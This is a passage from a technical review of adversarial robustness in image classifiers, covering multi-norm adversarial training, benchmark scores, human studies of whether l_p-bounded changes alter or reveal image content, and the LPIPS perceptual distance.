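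The l_2 radius guaranteed by the hull doesn't depend on image size, but the usual l_2 radius for ImageNet is larger. An l_1 radius of 40 and an l_infinity radius of 4/255 guarantee an l_2 radius of 0.79, about a quarter of the usual 3.

A network built from linear pieces gets this guarantee only if both balls fit inside the region around the image where the network is linear, and neither reaches the decision boundary. The region is convex, so it then contains the whole hull. Ordinary networks don't meet this condition at useful radii, because even short lines between images cross many regions. So Croce and Hein add a penalty to training that pushes the nearest region borders and decision boundaries away from each training image, in both l_1 and l_infinity distance. They report the first networks with non-trivial guarantees for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity together, on four datasets. They acknowledge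 in a later paper that the method works only for small networks and fairly small radii.

### Cheaper training against several norms

The same geometry suggests a shortcut for training larger networks, even without a proof. If a network that resists l_1 and l_infinity attacks also largely resists l_2 attacks, training can skip the l_2 attacks. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* tests a method called E-AT, which switches between l_1 and l_infinity attacks during training.

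In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter responded to Tramèr and Boneh with the main rival method, MSD. They argued that running three complete attacks and keeping the worst result is the wrong way to search three balls. MSD runs a single attack that, at every step, calculates the slopes of the loss once, tries an l_infinity step, an l_2 step and an l_1 step, and keeps whichever raises the loss the most. Training with MSD takes about twice as much computation as training against one norm, compared with three times for Tramèr and Boneh's methods. Maini and colleagues reported that MSD was more robust and more stable than either of those methods.

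To compare methods, Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against l_infinity changes and used each method to train a copy for three more passes through the training data. The radii were 8/255 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1.

| Further training | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | All three | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
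| Average of three attacks | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Worst of three attacks | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| One norm at random per batch | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Three passes raised l_1 accuracy by about 40 points and lowered l_infinity accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The methods hardly differ in the "all three" column, though their running times differ much more. MSD scores 0.4 points higher in that column than the older worst-of-three method, while the standard deviation between training runs of a single method was as high as 0.8 points.

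E-AT never trains on l_2 attacks, yet its l_2 accuracy matches that of methods that do. This supports the idea that l_2 robustness follows from robustness under l_1 and l_infinity, though the l_infinity-trained network was already fairly robust under l_2. With a much larger network, E-AT reached just over 51% accuracy against attacks from all three balls, a record for CIFAR-10 in 2022. A single pass of E-AT over ImageNet produced what Croce and Hein describe as the first ImageNet network robust under several norms.

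Tests by Scionis and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the choice of norms can matter less than the rest of the training. Their 20 CIFAR-10 networks include the one that Maini and colleagues trained against all three balls. At the same radii, it kept 40.3% accuracy under l_1, 58.9% under l_2 and 35.5% under l_infinity. A network trained only against l_2 changes did better on every norm, with 43.1%, 77.1% and 44.0%. The two networks were trained with different methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norms. Each score is for a single norm, so a network's accuracy against all three balls together is at most its lowest score.

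### Benchmark radii and scores

RobustBench publishes rankings for l_2 and l_infinity. It scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, at one radius per norm. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 networks, most of them from RobustBench, at the standard AutoAttack radii, including those for l_1. The table gives the highest accuracy for each norm under the stronger of AutoAttack and the researchers' own attack suite.

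| Images | Norm | Radius | Highest accuracy, 2026 tests | Winner trained against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity | 8/255 | 67.8% (two networks) | l_infinity |
| CIFAR-10 | l_2 | 0.5 | 77.1% | l_2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l_1 | 12 | 51.7% | l_1 |
| ImageNet | l_infinity | 4/255 | 53.9% | l_infinity |
| ImageNet | l_2 | 3 | 31.3% | l_infinity |
| ImageNet | l_1 | 40 | 40.7% | l_infinity |

These figures come from tests on 1,000 images per network. They aren't leaderboard entries, and the leaderboard may contain stronger networks. Each image counts for 0.1 points, so the winner's 0.1-point lead over the runner-up on ImageNet under l_infinity amounts to one image.

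A larger l_2 radius would have reversed the order of the two CIFAR-10 scores, so the table doesn't show that CIFAR-10 networks handle l_2 changes better than l_infinity changes. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against l_infinity changes, so the last two rows show how well that training carries over to other norms.

Robustness under one norm carries over very unevenly to others. Two of the ImageNet networks scored 45.2% and 46.0% under l_infinity, but 8.1% and 36.0% under l_1, and 4.8% and 25.6% under l_2. A leaderboard based only on l_infinity would list them as near equals.

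### How rankings change with the norm

A ranking at one radius may not hold at others, as *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* pointed out in 2020. Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a radius by measuring the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius. This area equals the mean smallest distance that the attacks found, counting the distance as zero for images the network already gets wrong. Their ranking is therefore close to the comparison that Carlini and Wagner made in 2016, but uses stronger attacks and many more networks.

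The score is the area divided by the area for an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network for that image. This division doesn't change the order of the networks. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks ranked very differently under different norms, on a scale from 1 (best) to 20.

| Network, by first author | Trained against | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
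| Gowal | l_infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade | l_2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang | l_1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong | l_0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini | l_1, l_2 and l_infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each specialist ranks first on its own norm. The networks by Rade and Jiang also do well on every norm except l_infinity, whereas the one by Gowal does well only on l_infinity. Training on the sparsest changes helps least on other norms, leaving the network near the bottom on all three. These rankings depend on which networks are in the pool. Twelve of the 20 were trained against l_infinity alone, so a network that is strong on other norms faces more competition on l_infinity.

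How the network by Maini and colleagues compares with others under a given norm also depends on the radius. At an l_2 radius of 0.5, it scored 58.9%, while an l_infinity-trained network scored 70.3%. Their curves of accuracy against radius cross at a larger radius, and the Maini network has a slightly larger total area under its curve. Both rankings are valid, because the score at 0.5 measures how often a network withstands small changes, while the area also counts how often it withstands larger ones.

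### Two radii that look alike

The clearest errors come from directly comparing the numbers for two norms. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) provides an example. It describes a system that looks for defects in photographs of factory products after seeing only a few normal examples. The system compares small patches of a new photograph with stored patches from the normal ones and gives the photograph a high score if it has unfamiliar patches. An attacker tries to raise the scores of normal products and lower those of defective ones.

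Khan and Krawczyk mainly test an l_infinity radius of 8/255, but they also test an l_2 radius of 64/255 in an appendix. The results below are for a defended system that has seen four normal examples. Each result is the probability that a random defective product scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Collection | No attack | l_infinity, 8/255 | l_2, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
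| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 59.4% | 73.3% |

Khan and Krawczyk conclude that an l_2 attacker is "structurally weaker" than an l_infinity attacker "at comparable nominal budgets", but the two budgets allow changes of very different sizes. Each photograph is 448 pixels square and has 602,112 coordinates. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 gives an l_2 size of 24.3, which is 97 times the l_2 radius in the test. A change as large as that radius allows, spread evenly, moves each coordinate by a twelfth of a brightness level, and rounding to an 8-bit file would erase it.

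The l_2 ball lets the attacker concentrate the change more than the l_infinity ball does here, since a single coordinate may move by 64 levels under l_2, compared with 8 under l_infinity. This contradicts their explanation that the weakness arises because l_2 forces the attacker to spread the change over all pixels.

The attack may also have been weaker than the radius allowed. For every norm, the paper's update rule moves each coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its slope, and then returns the image to the ball. Under l_2, the best step for a linear score is proportional to the slopes, so equal steps waste part of the permitted distance on coordinates that barely affect the score.

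Khan and Krawczyk attribute the good l_2 results to the weaker attack, which avoids the likely misreading that the system is especially robust to l_2 changes. Testing a range of l_2 radii, as they did for l_infinity, would have shown where the system starts to fail. Even then, the two curves would have separate horizontal axes, so comparing one point from each could not show which attacker is stronger.

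## Changed images that people label differently

For a given norm, the radius can also be so large that the ball around a photograph of a cat contains pictures that people would call dogs. A classifier that answers "dog" on those pictures is right, but the test counts it as fooled. Robust accuracy therefore measures robustness correctly only if people would give every image in the ball the same label as the original. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this assumption on 399 people.

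They showed originals and changed versions to separate groups of people and asked what each picture contained. If the groups disagree, the change has altered the picture's apparent content. They didn't ask how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways. Papernot and colleagues had already checked their altered digits in a similar way. People labelled 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 71% once the distortion passed a certain threshold.

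### Three groups of participants

Sharif and colleagues ran three studies, one each for the l_0 count, the l_2 norm and the l_infinity norm. In each study, the first group saw unaltered images. The second group saw images with changes that fooled a network but weren't meant to fool people, and the third saw images with changes of similar size that were meant to fool both. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The studies used the two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD.

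The l_0 study used 75 MNIST digits. For the second group, Sharif and colleagues ran an attack by Papernot and colleagues. It succeeded on 68 digits and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, or about 38. For the third group, a member of the team edited all 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's output. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35.

The other two studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 images. To control how the changes looked, Sharif and colleagues used structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images. In the l_2 study, the attack started from an image at distance 6 from the original and rescaled the change to that distance after every step. The starting image had high structural similarity to the original for the second group and low similarity for the third. The l_infinity study used PGD at radius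 0.1 and added an operation after each step that raised the similarity for the second group and lowered it for the third.

The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

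The edits had turned the digits into other digits, and people misread them with confidence. Their average confidence rating was 4.19, compared with 4.47 for the originals, and a majority vote would have labelled none of the 75 edited digits correctly. On the CIFAR-10 images meant to fool people, average confidence fell from above 4 to about 3, probably because many of those images had become unclear.

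People can score lower than the 57% for l_2 on images within distance 6 of the original. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 0.1 gives an l_2 size of only 5.5, so every image in the l_infinity study is also within l_2 distance 6 of its original. People scored 36% on the most confusing of those images.

### Would smaller radii have passed?

The l_2 radius of 6 used for CIFAR-10 is 12 times the usual 0.5, and the l_infinity radius of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by experiment because they found no published limit for changes that people don't notice. They took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues' test on preprocessed pixel values. Raw pixel values vary about half as much, so the equivalent change to them is closer to 0.05.

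The pictures were also only 28 or 32 pixels square, although participants saw enlarged versions too. Changing a few pixels can alter a large part of a picture that small.

Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might have passed the test at smaller radii, but warn that attacks might also fail there. For digits, later attacks suggest that some radii are small enough for people to pass but large enough for attacks to succeed. CornerSearch fooled a different MNIST network by changing a median of seven pixels, a fifth of the number the hand edits needed. But nobody in the Sharif study tried to change the label people give a digit by editing only seven pixels, so its results can't show whether a seven-pixel limit would prevent such changes.

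An l_p ball can contain pictures that look like other objects even if an ordinary attack never produces them, so the results also don't mean that published adversarial examples look like other objects. Such pictures matter more for certificates and adversarial training, which require a classifier to give the same answer throughout the ball.

### Digits that change inside the customary ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that changes within the usual MNIST radius of 0.3 can alter the label people give an image. They looked for small changes that alter people's label but not the classifier's, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example because the classifier fails to respond to a change that matters.

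Their program searches the training set for a picture that is similar to a test digit but shows a different digit. It may rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to six pixels, and slant or resize it. Under l_infinity, the program then moves the original as far towards the chosen picture as the radius allows. Under l_0, it groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. It keeps the combination that an image generator scores as most like a real digit, which halves the number of changed pixels on average.

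The researchers made 100 images this way for each setting and edited others by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

| Change allowed | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| l_0, 26 pixels on average when successful | program | 55% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
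| l_infinity, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

At radius 0.4, a new stroke can reach a brightness of 0.4 while an old one fades to 0.6, so they look almost equally bright. This probably explains why the hand edits became much more effective.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the changed images that people now labeled differently. At radius 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label to 33% of them, and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues gave it to none. The thresholds in that network's first layer may explain this, because a stroke with a brightness of 0.3 may fall below them and vanish. Every robust network tested agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. In another series of networks, agreement fell as the training radius grew, and it was already lower than the ordinary network's at radii below 0.1.

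A certificate does not prevent this failure. One network was proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under every l_infinity change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, it gave the original label for 96% but matched people's labels for only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels for 12%. The proof is correct, but the right answer in it is always the original digit's label, even when people would read the changed image as a different digit.

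*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large image changes that leave a network's answer the same. It leaves open whether robustness to small changes carries over to these large ones, and notes that nobody has yet tested them with the methods for measuring human responses.

### Two balls with an image in common

A picture with two greyscale pixels is enough to show how a classifier can be too insensitive. Suppose people call the picture "dark" if its first pixel is below 0.5 and "bright" if it is above, and ignore the second pixel. The data contain two originals:

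- A = (0.3, 0.1), which people call dark;
- B = (0.7, 0.9), which people call bright.

The first pixel of each original is 0.2 from the cutoff, so within an l_infinity radius below 0.2, no change alters the label people give. At a radius of 0.3, the ball around A contains (0.55, 0.1), which people call bright. A classifier that follows people's rule changes its answer there, and a similar change to B also crosses the cutoff, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0%.

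A second classifier uses only the second pixel, with a cutoff of 0.5. That pixel is at most 0.4 in the ball around A and at least 0.6 in the ball around B, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 100%. But people label these images by the first pixel alone, and the classifier mislabels (0.55, 0.1).

At radius 0.45 the two balls overlap. The image (0.5, 0.5) differs from each original by 0.2 in the first pixel and 0.4 in the second, so it belongs to both. The test requires the answer "dark" because of A and "bright" because of B. No classifier can give both answers, so robust accuracy on these two images is at most 50%. For any p of 1 or more, two balls of radius ε overlap whenever their centres are at most 2ε apart, because the midpoint then lies in both.

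Between radii of 0.2 and 0.4, people's labels change inside the balls, but a classifier can still get a perfect score. This also seems to be true of MNIST at radii of 0.3 and 0.4. Two different digits usually have some pixel that is ink in one and blank in the other. That puts them nearly 1 apart under l_infinity, so their balls don't meet until the radius is close to 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that networks can learn to be too insensitive because the data omit the images that would expose the mistake. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited number of them might include no digit with a faint extra stroke. The data also contain shortcuts like the second pixel in the example. One is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful after changes of 0.4, though it should be little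 help in identifying handwritten 8s in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

Two original images that people label differently can be very close under the l_0 count. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) shows a 6 that becomes a 5 when a single pixel changes. If an attacker may change one pixel, each image lies in the other's ball.

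Shrinking the radius until people give every permitted image the same label as its original would exclude many harmless changes. Sharif and colleagues give examples of CIFAR-10 pictures that people still recognise after a slight rotation and shift, though they are at l_2 distances of at least 15.8 from their originals. One could also set a separate radius for each image, but they note that this would need an automatic way to choose it.

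Another measure of distance might do better than an l_p norm, but the ideal one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, one could store a single example of each class and label any new picture correctly by its nearest example. Structural similarity falls well short of this. Sharif and colleagues found a higher similarity between pictures of two different animals (0.89) than between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself (0.77).

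### The highest meaningful score at 8/255

The best evidence for CIFAR-10 at its usual l_infinity radius comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and marked their confidence in each label as high or low.

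The three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The people later labelled the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack accounts for much of the difficulty.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one was right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had given these images features of another animal or object, such as a bird or a dog. The rest showed no clear object of the right class.

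If people would also label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. The network's score of 73.71% is therefore closer to human performance than a comparison with 100% would suggest. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The 90% limit for CIFAR-10 depends on the network attacked. AutoAttack generated these images against one network, and attacking a different one would produce different images, with more or fewer invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that nobody attacked the human labellers directly, so the figure doesn't measure human robustness. The labellers were few, belonged to the research team and knew the dataset well. The images were also harder than average before any attack. The network classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly,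 so it had already misclassified about 632 of the 2,629.

A network could score above 90% by keeping the original label on pictures that people no longer label that way, as the robust MNIST networks did. Above 90%, a higher score may mean that the network agrees with people less. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore propose having people identify invalid images and removing them from the benchmark. People's labels can also show that an attack leaves images recognizable. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric masks, a change not defined by an l_p ball, and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.

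The evidence of the same problem on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is weaker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) defends Fort's own network against a published attack. That attack had restarted up to 20 times from its own altered image and allowed a fresh 8/255 each time, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort instead measured every change from the original image, and still found some successful attacks at 8/255. He showed two of them to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, and most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had. These are only two images, and Fort chose them himself, so they can't show how common this is.

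### Larger photographs

For photographs of ordinary size, whether people label a changed image differently depends heavily on which network is used to compute the change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels by l_2 distances of up to 30. Random changes of that size don't affect people's labels, and two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and labelled it as one of nine kinds of animal.

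Changes designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the attack used a network adversarially trained at l_2 radius 3, about 90% of people's answers at distance 30 no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Results were similar for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by contrast, attacked images biased people's choices significantly only when people answered quickly.

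An l_2 distance of 30 is ten times the customary ImageNet radius and changes each coordinate by about 20 brightness levels if spread evenly. Gaziv and colleagues needed a distance of about 9 before people chose the intended animal even 10% of the time. Changes within the customary radius of 3 therefore seem much less likely to alter people's labels, at least for these photographs and the attacks Gaziv and colleagues tried. Small objects could be an exception, because replacing one changes few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at a distance of 19.

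Even if no label changes inside the ball, a robust classifier may disagree with people about images outside it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested four robust ImageNet networks on 1,008 pictures, each made with an image generator so that two of the networks gave different answers. Sixty people chose between the two answers. Each network agreed with individual participants about half the time on the pictures made to separate it from another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

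The networks' average agreement with participants had to be close to one half, because whichever answer a person chose, one of the two networks had given it. None of the four did clearly better than the rest, which is more informative. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

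## When people notice a change

People can notice changes to a photograph that are much too small to make them label it differently. Tests of people's labels therefore can't show whether they notice the changes inside an l_p ball, although many papers on attacks assume they don't. For *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Ayon Sen, Xiaojin Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured changes with an l_p norm. Of those 27, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, about half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

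### Turning up a change until it shows

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and showed them three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each photograph was 299 pixels square and had 268,203 coordinates. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time, and could step back at any point, as far as the original. They submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different from the original.

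Each photograph came with ten patterns of change. Eight of them change a chosen set of coordinates by the same number of brightness levels, called the strength. Coordinates below 128 go up and the others go down, so none can leave the valid range at strengths up to 128. Participants who still saw nothing at 128 could give up. The other two patterns came from attacks on the Inception v3 network, one using a single sign step and one using PGD.

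Sen and colleagues used four extra trials to identify people who were clicking without looking. In these trials, the picture stayed the same up to strength 19 and turned very noisy at 20. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped between 18 and 22 in all four.

### Patterns of equal size under every norm

If an l_p norm described what people notice, each photograph would have a radius that separates the changes people overlook from the changes they see. The radius could differ between photographs, but within one photograph it would be the same for every pattern of change.

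By the earlier formula, a pattern that moves s coordinates by a levels each has l_p size a × s^(1/p). Two patterns with the same s therefore have the same size at the same strength a, whatever p is. If an l_p ball describes which changes go unnoticed, people should start to notice both patterns at the same strength. The researcher can check this without knowing p or the radius.

In the cat image, one pattern changed the red values of 288 pixels scattered at random, and another changed the red values of 288 pixels around the eyes. The median strength at which people noticed the change was 62 for the scattered pixels and 37 for the eyes. At these medians, the scattered change was 1.68 times as large as the change around the eyes under every norm. If people noticed changes of equal norm equally easily, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 experiments.

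A comparison on the panda gave a similar result. The median strength at which people noticed a change was 57.5 when it affected the red values of 288 scattered pixels, and 31 when it affected all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 coordinates. Shuffling the changes among the coordinates doesn't alter their l_p norm, so the norm can't capture where a change falls or whether a pixel's three colours change together.

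Another result on the panda is even harder to reconcile with an l_p norm. The median strength at which people noticed a change was 6 when it covered only a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, and 9.5 when it covered the whole picture. At the same strength, the whole-picture change includes everything in the square and moves another 237,600 coordinates by the same amount. Its l_p norm is therefore at least as large for every p, yet it was harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

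The l_0 count needs a separate argument because it ignores strength. Moving 288 coordinates by one level gives the same count as moving them by 128 levels. People first noticed most patterns at a strength between these two, so the count alone does not determine whether they notice a change.

### The common norms one at a time

Sen and colleagues also tested the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms individually. For each norm, they compared the sizes at which people first noticed each of two patterns on the same photograph. The sizes below are medians, converted to a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

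| Norm | Photograph | Size of one pattern when noticed | Size of another when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | Panda | Single sign step: 4,190 | All colours of 96 scattered pixels: 35 |
| l_2 | Macaw | Every coordinate: 17.3 | PGD: 4.1 |
| l_infinity | Cat | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 0.137 | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 0.047 |

The two sizes in each row would be about equal if the norm matched perception. They differ by a factor of 120 under l_1, 4.2 under l_2 and 2.9 under l_infinity.

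These thresholds also suggest that changes within the customary ImageNet radii can be visible. A sign step changes nearly every coordinate by the same amount, so an l_1 size of 4,190 means a change of about four brightness levels per coordinate, which is the customary l_infinity radius of 4/255. About half the participants had noticed the change by that point. The change to 96 scattered pixels became visible at an l_1 size of 35, a little below the customary radius of 40. However, the participants could look back at the original, and their pictures were larger than the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

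### Why p = 3 fitted least badly

A norm that fails these tests could still be a useful approximation. To compare values of p, Sen and colleagues divided the l_p norm of each just-noticeable change by the l_p norm of the photograph. They then measured how much this ratio varied across participants and patterns, since an ideal measure would give the same ratio every time. The variation was smallest at p = 3.

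The rectangle and the square on the cat show why an intermediate p might fit better. People noticed the rectangle, with 288 coordinates, at a strength of 35, and the square, with 30,603, at 12. The rectangle's change is 2.9 times as large as the square's under l_infinity, which ignores area. Under l_2, which gives area too much weight, the square's change is 3.5 times as large as the rectangle's, but at p = 3 it is only 1.6 times as large.

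The best-fitting p is well above the 1.3 to 1.5 that Eilers and colleagues recommended from computed measures. The fit was still poor, with considerable variation even at p = 3. The comparison also left out trials in which people gave up, as they often did when only one coordinate changed.

Three other measures varied more than the l_3 norm:

- structural similarity;
- earth mover's distance, which treats each image as a collection of pixel values and measures how far those values must move to turn one collection into the other;
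- the distance between the outputs of Inception v3's last hidden layer.

Of these measures, network distance was the worst at predicting when people would notice a change. For the macaw image, people noticed a change at a network distance of 1.8 when it altered 288 scattered red values, but at 13.6 when it came from a PGD attack. An attack is designed to disturb the network's internal responses, so it can produce a large network distance before people see much.

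The study used only three photographs, and its participants could always go back to the original. Someone inspecting images in practice may never see the original and would probably miss larger changes than the participants did. The results show that no l_p ball contains all unnoticed changes and excludes all noticed ones, but a small enough ball could still contain only unnoticed changes.

### Rating the output of attacks

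Most of the patterns in that experiment were artificial, but Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) used pictures made by six common attacks in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They ran each attack at five strengths on 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 pictures. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

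The table shows how closely several measures matched the average ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The linear correlation compares the ratings with each measure's values after fitting a curve, while the rank correlation compares only the order of the images.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 count | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| l_2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| l_infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |
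| Structural similarity | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that l_p norms are unsuitable for measuring what people see in adversarial examples. Their evidence is strong against l_infinity but much weaker against l_2. Of the 18 measures tested, only Most Apparent Distortion, which was designed to imitate human vision, ranked the images better than l_2 did. The peak signal-to-noise ratio has the same rank correlation as l_2 because it restates the l_2 distance in decibels.

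This good result for l_2 doesn't contradict the experiment with the panda, macaw and cat. The attacked images behind the l_2 result ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, so a measure could score well by separating weak attacks from strong ones. In the panda, macaw and cat experiment, Sen and colleagues kept the size of the change constant and varied its position or colour, which the l_2 norm ignores.

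### Small shifts and equal errors

A change can also be hard to notice and yet lie far outside the usual balls. For example, a 32 by 32 picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same after a sideways shift of one pixel. But the shift swaps black and white at every pixel, so every coordinate moves by 1 and the l_2 distance is 55.43, the largest possible for a colour image of that size.

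Ordinary photographs contain fewer edges, but a slight movement still changes many coordinates by a lot. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates changed in each of the two rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that Sharif and colleagues measured. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck. The l_2 distance was at least 15.83 and the l_infinity distance at least 0.87, about 32 and 28 times the usual radii.

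Enlarging the ball to include shifted or rotated images doesn't work, because it would need an l_infinity radius of 0.87, and a radius of 0.5 is already enough to turn every picture grey. The rule would have to allow shifts and rotations separately. Sharif and colleagues note that defences against l_p changes fail on images altered this way.

Images at the same distance from an original can also look very different from one another. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reprints a figure by Wang and Bovik (2009) in which all the images have the same squared error, but some look much farther from the original than others.

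In the macaw results, the pattern that changed every coordinate reduced contrast by raising dark values and lowering bright ones. People typically noticed it at an l_2 distance of 17.3, compared with 4.1 for the PGD change. At a distance of 10, most of them would therefore have seen the PGD change but not the loss of contrast.

### A distance computed by a network

One alternative is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the measure based on network responses that Shirian and colleagues used to compare photographs. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses it to define the permitted set.

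To calculate the distance, one passes both images through a network such as AlexNet. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. The calculation has three steps:

- scale the list at every position to l_2 length 1;
- divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large grids don't dominate;
- join the numbers from all layers into one long list, φ(x).

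The LPIPS distance between images x and x' is then

||φ(x) − φ(x')||_2

This is still a Euclidean distance, but between network responses instead of pixel values. The original version also weights the responses to match human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights so they could use any network without collecting new judgements.

The permitted set contains every image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. It is harder to search than an l_p ball, because no simple clipping rule brings an image back inside. The strongest attack in the paper maximises

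lead of the best wrong label − λ × (excess LPIPS distance)

where the excess is zero inside the permitted set. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a successful image within the limit.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The two pictures appeared for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and people said whether they were the same. Seven attacks, each at three strengths, produced the altered pictures. People called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time.

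Across attacks, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS followed people's answers better than the l_2 distance did. Because the correlation uses averages for whole attacks, it is weaker evidence of how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a particular change to one picture.

### Training against the learned distance

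Laidlaw and colleagues then used the LPIPS set for adversarial training. They tested the resulting network on five attacks it had not been trained against: l_infinity and l_2 changes, changes to the frequencies that JPEG files store, slight warping, and recolouring. The table compares this network with two trained on changes within l_p balls.

| Test | Trained on l_infinity | Trained on l_2 | Trained on LPIPS |
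|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| l_infinity | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| l_2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
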